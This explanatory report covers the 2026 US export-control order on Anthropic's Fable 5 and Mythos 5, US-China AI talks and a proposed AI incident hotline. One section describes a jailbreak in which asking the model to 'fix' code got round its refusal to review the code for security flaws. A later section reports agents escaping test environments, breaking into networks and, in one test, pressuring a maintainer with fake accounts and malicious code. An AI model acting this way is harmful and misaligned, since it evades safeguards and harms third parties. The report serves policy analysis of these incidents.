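Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first days.

- **Tuesday 9 June:** Anthropic released both models. It had told the government about the date several times, and a source close to the company said that officials had not objected.
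- **Thursday 11 June:** In the evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **Friday 12 June:** Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said that at 1pm they gave it 90 minutes to do so. The order arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm users had lost access.
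- **13 and 14 June:** Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington for talks.
- **Monday 15 June:** By now about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.
- **Monday 22 June:** The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies urged companies to use AI in their own defence. The order still barred four of the five countries from the model best suited to the job.
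- **Friday 26 June:** Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's own.
- **Tuesday 30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice. Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners after the legal bar had ended. AISI must have regained access to Mythos 5 at some point, since in December it published a comparison of the model with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

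### The legal instrument

The order was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter can also apply to people inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office uses a controlled technology, the law can treat that as a "deemed export" to Canada.

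Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

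The lawyers found several weaknesses. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. Three opinions it published from 2009 to 2014 indicated that remote use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule also concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which makes it an odd basis for restricting users in allied countries, such as a hospital in Leeds.

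*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export controls assume a thing crosses a border, but a model like Fable 5 stays on its servers and only access to it crosses. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the Commerce Department's order. The department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, so a court had little time to rule before then.

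### Who found the flaw

Researchers at Amazon found the flaw that prompted the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) instead linked the order to AISI, because the head of AISI's red team had announced on 9 June that his staff had jailbroken Fable 5. The article called this connection unclear and also mentioned the Amazon report.

The evidence that Amazon's report triggered the order is much stronger. Anthropic, Axios' sources and the Wall Street Journal all traced the order to that report. AISI's jailbreak is also an unlikely trigger because Anthropic had published it at launch, two days before Amazon's call alarmed officials in Washington.

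*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a review of Amazon's report that security expert Katie Moussouris carried out at Anthropic's request. Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to review faulty code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it wrote repairs that revealed where the flaws were. They then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and ones they had planted themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

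### Washington's case, and how good it was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the government's case in public. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, Tom's Hardware reports. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

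Officials also worried about Chinese access. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The report did not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Semafor later reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would help explain why officials did not exempt allies, since a Chinese spy could reach the model through an allied company.

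The general worry was reasonable, because an attacker who fully broke Fable 5's safeguards would have had one of the best hacking tools in the world, but the particular evidence in Amazon's report was weak. Anthropic gave the report's single exploit to eight other models, and all eight could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models. Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but the signatories of the open letter, who came from many companies, also argued that other models could do the same work.

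The remedy did not fit the problem either, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, any American user could still have exploited the flaw, while British and Australian defenders would have lost access to the model.

Anthropic did give the government a fix, a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and Anthropic conceded that the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised American officials wider access to important new models before release, early warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research, but it made no similar promises to the allies. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government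 had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the allies reacted

British politicians complained that a foreign government had switched off a tool their country was using. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model and British researchers had been studying it. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, argued that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". He also blamed Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building its own AI. Neither man was speaking for the government.

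A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU had particular reason to be annoyed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost the offer within days. French politicians who wanted European AI had a new argument. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control.

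Canada published a national AI strategy in the same week as the order. In it, the government promised alliances with like-minded countries so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. The government must have written the strategy before the order, so Canadian doubts about relying on American technology predated it.

The G7 leaders met in France a few days later, amid attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Such a scheme would suit the Five Eyes, who would probably be among the first to get access, but Chatham House warned that it would deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Its experts also objected to the June order because shutting out foreign AI institutes means that fewer people are looking for a model's dangers, and the allies would be worse prepared for a crisis that hit them all.

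### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The next dispute was about discoveries made with AI, and this time the NSA was directly involved. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also found other weaknesses, which they had reported to the US government but not published. That week American officials urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

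Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

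The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC also commented, saying that Anthropic's published papers were separate from the unpublished discoveries, which concern encryption now in use. The NCSC therefore knew enough to tell the two apart. It is unclear whether it heard from the laboratories or the NSA, and how much technical detail it received. Even less information is available about Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

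The 1955 text of the intelligence pact would not settle what the NSA must share with its partners in this case. It lets either side withhold a code-breaking technique by giving notice, and a flaw in widely used encryption is much closer to a technique than to a decoded message. The text also doesn't cover discoveries made by a private company.

The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A small, secret team could keep a dangerous method away from criminals while everyone changes their encryption, but it could also give the NSA time to use the method first. Allies that use the same encryption have reason to care which consideration mattered more to the agency, but no public evidence shows this. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume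 such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

### Disputes over ordinary intelligence

Governments also withhold ordinary intelligence from their partners when they disagree about policy. On 5 March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. British newspapers reported that the United States had also told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. Originator control gave the United States the right to impose that restriction.

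Later that year Britain reportedly used the same kind of power against the United States. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. It had long helped the Americans find such boats so that the coast guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September American forces began destroying boats and killing the people aboard, and British officials thought this was illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false, and the account depends on CNN's unnamed sources. If they were right, Britain was enforcing the alliance's old rule against using shared intelligence for other purposes.

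| Case | What happened | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence | To press Ukraine to negotiate | About a week |
| Autumn 2025 | Britain reportedly stopped giving the United States intelligence on boats | Fear of taking part in unlawful killings | Unclear |
| June 2026 | The United States barred all foreigners from two AI models | A way past one model's safeguards | 18 days |
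| December 2026 | The NSA reportedly asked two laboratories to pause cryptography research | Apparently, newly found weaknesses in encryption | The laboratories announced no pause |

In the two intelligence disputes, Washington wanted Ukraine to change its policy, and Britain reportedly wanted no part in particular military strikes. The June order did not stem from a dispute with the allies. They lost access because an American company and the US government disagreed about a filter, and the allies could do nothing to settle that disagreement.

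Losing a hosted model is also more sudden and complete than losing shared intelligence. An agency that stops receiving reports keeps the old ones and usually has some sources of its own, while a hospital or bank cut off from a hosted model can't use it at all. It can switch to another model, but the best alternatives will probably come from other American companies, which the Commerce Department could restrict in the same way.

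Britain had Caribbean intelligence to withhold that the United States wanted, but none of the four smaller allies has an AI model that Americans would miss. Britain's closest equivalent is AISI, whose staff found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. American developers value that skill, which gives Britain some influence with them. But if AISI refused to test American models in protest at being shut out, Britain would know even less about the systems that worry it most.

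## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. In 2024 they also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments take up only a few sentences in the two governments' summaries of their meetings. The two countries have no AI treaty, and neither has publicly promised the other to test, limit or delay any model. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, an American official reported a further understanding on military AI, but no known joint text confirms it.

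| Meeting | Who led | AI matters on the table | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department officials; China's foreign ministry | Technical risks, domestic rules, global governance | Separate summaries, no joint statement |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | AI and nuclear weapons | A sentence on human control of nuclear use |
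| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Possible guardrails, further talks | A Chinese announcement that the two would hold a dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Runaway agents, non-state actors, a warning line | A short Chinese statement that the talks had taken place |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | The dialogue and the warning line | Parallel texts from the two governments |
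| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human control, military AI, guardrails | Separate accounts that only partly match |

### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation.

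Expectations were low for the first talks on AI between the two governments. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, quoted an American official who wanted an exchange of views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. The two sides also planned to explain how they define "risk" and "safety". According to Beijing Review's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China's foreign ministry gave a broader agenda that included global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room for complaints about American limits on chip sales.

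Each government then published its own summary. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing also called them constructive, but said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later newsletter article, found no specific projects or new rules in either summary.

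Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports, but it never took place.

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady its relationship with Washington, as it had with climate talks, according to Geopolitechs. It therefore put specialists on America in charge, with the science ministry, the internet regulator and other technical agencies in support. The United States wanted instead to manage particular risks, so it sent technology and security officials. If one of them had asked how a Chinese laboratory checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the diplomat leading the Chinese delegation would probably have had to refer the question to Beijing.

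MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

Each side also brought a complaint to Geneva that the other delegation lacked the authority to settle. The American officials could not lift chip controls on their own, and the Chinese diplomats did not run the agencies that Washington suspected of misusing AI. The two governments disagreed about global rules as well. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the United States avoided even words such as "rules" and "standards".

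But none of this had stopped the governments from agreeing to meet again. The change of American government in January 2025 better explains why they didn't. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's position continued under the new administration, and mainly blames how Washington had staffed the channel. The Trump administration then concentrated on chips. The mismatch in Geneva probably mattered because it left the talks with so few results that the new administration lost almost nothing by dropping them.

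### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's summary of the meeting included the same commitment, so the statement is unusually well documented for this subject.

The statement also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform that decision. Suppose an AI system analyses radar and satellite data and reports incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but might have little to go on except the system's report. The statement provides no way to check compliance, and neither military is likely to let the other inspect its command systems. It is a political statement with no legal force, so it now depends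 on President Trump's willingness to honour what Biden agreed to.

Some Chinese experts want to build on the Lima statement. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University to include Britain, France and Russia and to agree on more detailed red lines. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The article also credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The timing is consistent with that claim, but China's published agenda for Geneva did not mention nuclear weapons, and the two presidents could have agreed on one sentence without that meeting.

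### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for the next year and a half. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, as CGTN (2026) reports. He gave no agenda or date. The White House had published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May but, according to Geopolitechs, had not formally announced an AI dialogue when China did.

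The two presidents agreed that their governments would talk. Some outlets wrongly described this as a signed AI safety pact, but neither government announced or published one. Trump's own account also rules one out. When Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he answered, "That could be," and added that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two were competing.

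Bessent may have contributed to the confusion by telling CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. In diplomacy a protocol can be a binding agreement, but Bessent was describing a plan. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

Other Chinese comments from that month suggest what Beijing might accept. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, provided both sides give as well as receive. She warns that China would not accept "being folded passively into" reviews that the United States had designed alone. Cai was not speaking for the government, but her condition would rule out letting American testers examine Chinese models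 without giving anything in return.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side, according to Quartz (2026). The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on the American side. The article has only one sentence on AI and does not say what the delegations discussed.

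China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Bessent and He had led their respective sides in the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry also promised to stay in close contact about follow-up work under the same mechanism. The Geneva talks had come earlier, so this dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism.

Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC the day after the talks that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He hoped they would reach a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors. Asked about the accidental hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's tools, he blamed OpenAI's managers rather than "a group of agents". He also said that AI laboratories could slow their research at any time.

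His comments suggest that the American agenda had widened since May to include AI safety problems such as a runaway agent. In May he had talked mainly about keeping models away from non-state actors, which is a question of AI security.

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days after the New York talks. The White House published the results of the visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. China's version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together.

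| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
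| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement among the eight points |

The most obvious difference is what the two sides call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China used "AI" throughout its text and has done so since. Either Xi agreed to the change and his officials ignored it, or the White House presented a polite response as an agreement.

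The name could cause a practical problem, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and less capable systems can also cause incidents. Read literally, the American text would not cover an ordinary AI agent that hacked a hospital. But Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. They would be wise to confirm this before they need the line.

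The dates differ more subtly, in that China committed to an exchange in November, while the White House's "by November" also allowed an earlier one. Neither text requires the exchange to be a separate meeting of experts. The Korea Times read the American passage as referring to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would have to report. Neither text's passage on AI names the officials in charge or includes a promise about how companies develop or release models. China's text also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not connect it to AI.

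CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That is a fair assessment of the AI passage. In four months, the governments had moved from an announcement by one of them to matching written commitments, but only to keep talking and to set up a communication channel.

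### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The September texts had not mentioned testing.

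Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on military AI. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI systems make, and that the systems should not be autonomous for major military actions. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne reports.

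The broader version would require a person to take part whenever an AI system made a military decision, even a small one such as a patrol drone choosing its route. The narrower version would require a person to be involved only in launching a major operation, after which drones could choose their own targets. Neither version defines "major", and "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves two hundred with a single click.

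China's published account contains neither version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the report by Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general appeal by Xi, not an agreement, and it does not mention the military. Xinhua also reports that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it reports nothing from him on military decisions.

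The Shenzhen understanding is therefore an American official's account of a conversation. Bessent travelled with Trump and leads the AI talks, so he was well placed to know what the presidents discussed. He also called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, which gave him a reason to present it generously. His account would be more convincing if the Pentagon or China's defence ministry had described the same rule, since as Treasury Secretary he does not command any forces.

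The Lima statement is better documented than Bessent's version but covers much less. If China confirmed his version, the two countries' agreement would extend from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. The wording would be weaker, though, because it would refer to human involvement rather than human control, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" in some headlines is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC. Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. Xinhua's report does not include the phrase. By Trump's account, he and Xi agreed that some guardrails would be desirable but did not adopt any.

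### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of the AI dialogue they had promised for November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which might count as the "exchange" in the September texts. But neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session between delegations.

A later Chinese article also leaves it unclear whether the delegations had met. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The editors may have reused old wording, so the delegations could already have met, but the caption makes it less likely that they had held a well-publicised round in Shenzhen.

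The difference matters because a conversation between leaders cannot accomplish what Bessent had promised. Specialists need days to compare how two countries test models, because they have to go through particular tests, scores and failures. Two presidents with an hour to talk, who also have to discuss tariffs, Taiwan and Iran, have time for little more than a statement of principle.

### Finance and trade officials in charge

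The new talks have stronger political backing than those in Geneva. Bessent is a cabinet member and He Lifeng is a vice-premier, so both can take proposals directly to their presidents. Their teams also meet often because they have tariffs to negotiate. An analysis from Fudan University, written before the governments had settled the teams, described the trade mechanism as a relatively frequent and stable channel. The Geneva channel met only once, which made it easier for a new government to drop.

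The same analysis predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade-related issues, including export controls. That could help if it gives each side something to offer. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested that Washington consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. MacCarthy and Schonander instead want to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models so that the talks can stay a modest exchange of technical practice.

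Their advice is safer for an exchange about runaway agents, where each country gains if the other avoids an accident. A government that expects lower tariffs in return for such information has a reason to withhold it until the offer is good enough. But their advice will be hard to follow when the same two people negotiate both subjects. Bessent's department also imposes financial sanctions on Chinese hacking companies, so his Chinese counterparts may well raise those too.

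The AI talks could also suffer from a trade dispute that has nothing to do with AI. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapsed and He and Bessent stopped meeting, the AI dialogue would need another forum. The arrangement has survived some strain so far. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, but the presidents still met three days later and discussed AI.

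A lack of technical expertise is a more immediate weakness. Neither leader's office tests AI models. The US government's testing specialists work at CAISI, which is part of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department, and Lutnick and Bessent have publicly disagreed over chip restrictions. China's technical agencies supported its diplomats in Geneva, but their role in the new talks is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident line. If both leaders bring only trade negotiators, they will repeat Geneva's mistake with more senior officials.

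Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is one early test of the dialogue. In the month of the Shenzhen summit, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the model's hacking abilities. Neither government's September text forbids such releases. Moonshot's decision suggests that the talks have not yet changed what companies release, or that the two sides do not share Bessent's aim.

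### Trump's objection to rules and Xi's call for coordination

Trump and Xi describe the purpose of cooperation differently. On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks. After the September summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

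Neither the United States nor China has shown much wish to slow its own AI companies. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes how both reacted in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States.

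The main disagreement is about who should write any rules. China wants a broad international process centered on the UN. The Trump administration prefers to deal with China directly and to leave American companies mostly free. Xi's call for coordination is easy for him to make, since it commits China to nothing specific and makes it look like the more responsible power. The same is partly true of Trump, who can support minimum guardrails because nobody has defined them.

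The two governments could agree on a dialogue and a warning line because neither measure restricts companies or requires the governments to settle who writes the rules. A shared standard for testing models before release would be much harder to agree on, because Trump might see it as the beginning of global governance, and China would reject a standard that Washington had written alone.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. They already have tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss there, according to AsiaOne. They could also put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. The same sentence in both governments' summaries, as in Lima, would show whether China accepts the rule on military AI, and which of Bessent's versions.

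## Would a US-China channel for AI incidents work?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could help after an accident, if the responsible government knows the accident has happened and the other government reads the message. It would help much less during a deliberate attack, and China has often left earlier crisis lines unanswered. The two governments have not published the details that will determine how useful the channel is, and they may not have settled them.

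### What is public about the channel

The public record on the channel consists of one sentence in each government's September summary and a few remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of it. According to Stan, the proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. EconoTimes reports that in November Bessent described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

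| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious incident" | Any definition of "serious" |
| Who staffs the line? | Trade and finance officials lead the wider talks | The office at either end, and its hours |
| How fast must the other side reply? | Bessent expects prompt warnings | Any deadline for a reply |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | Whether either side must investigate, help or explain |

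Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions the channel. Xinhua does report that the two countries will draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be a natural place for the missing procedures.

### What should count as an incident?

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, gives the most careful public definition of an AI incident. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and which endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less accurate would not qualify. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

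Several events from 2026 show how hard it would be to apply that definition. In July, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

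Since nothing was damaged, the AISI case probably falls outside the definition. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have spread to every company that used the project, including Chinese ones. A warning would have been most useful before that happened, when the only evidence was a suspicious code contribution. It is also unclear who should have sent the warning, because a British institute was running an American company's model and Britain is not part of the US-China channel.

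Other agents escaped their test environments. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* lists four companies that disclosed such escapes in summer 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) says that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

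The Australian case probably best shows what the channel is for. Karson and Koh's definition would exclude it because the damage was slight. But if the same model had entered a Chinese health ministry's server, investigators in Beijing would have found an American intrusion into a government network, with no way of knowing that it came from a test. A better trigger would therefore be entry into the other country's systems, whatever the damage. That rule would also be easier to apply quickly than one that requires officials to judge how serious the harm might become.

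In the most dangerous case, which involved no escape, an American military analyst used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN story relayed by Biddle. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it by force. This comes close to meeting Karson and Koh's definition, since the model's error put lives at risk. Yet Washington would be very unlikely to report it, because doing so would reveal how it watches Chinese shipping and how close it came to boarding a ship by mistake.

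### How should the two governments build it?

The US and China already have a presidential line, announced in 1998, and a defence line, agreed in 2008. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, would accept either a dedicated AI line or a promise to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Using an existing line would save time and negotiation. But Karson and Koh point out that calls on the defence line need 48 hours' notice, and that neither line has staff who could explain what an AI system is doing. The case for a new line is stronger, because an AI agent can do most of its damage in less than two days.

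Proposals differ on whether the military or civilian agencies should run the channel. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline. He is concerned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. In one version of their plan, the US State Department and CAISI would run the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator would run the Chinese end.

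Civilians are better suited to handling accidents at companies, which account for most cases so far. Officers on the defence line would better understand an incident such as a military drone straying off course. The trade negotiators who lead the current talks seem the least suitable, since they are unlikely to be on duty at night or able to read a server log.

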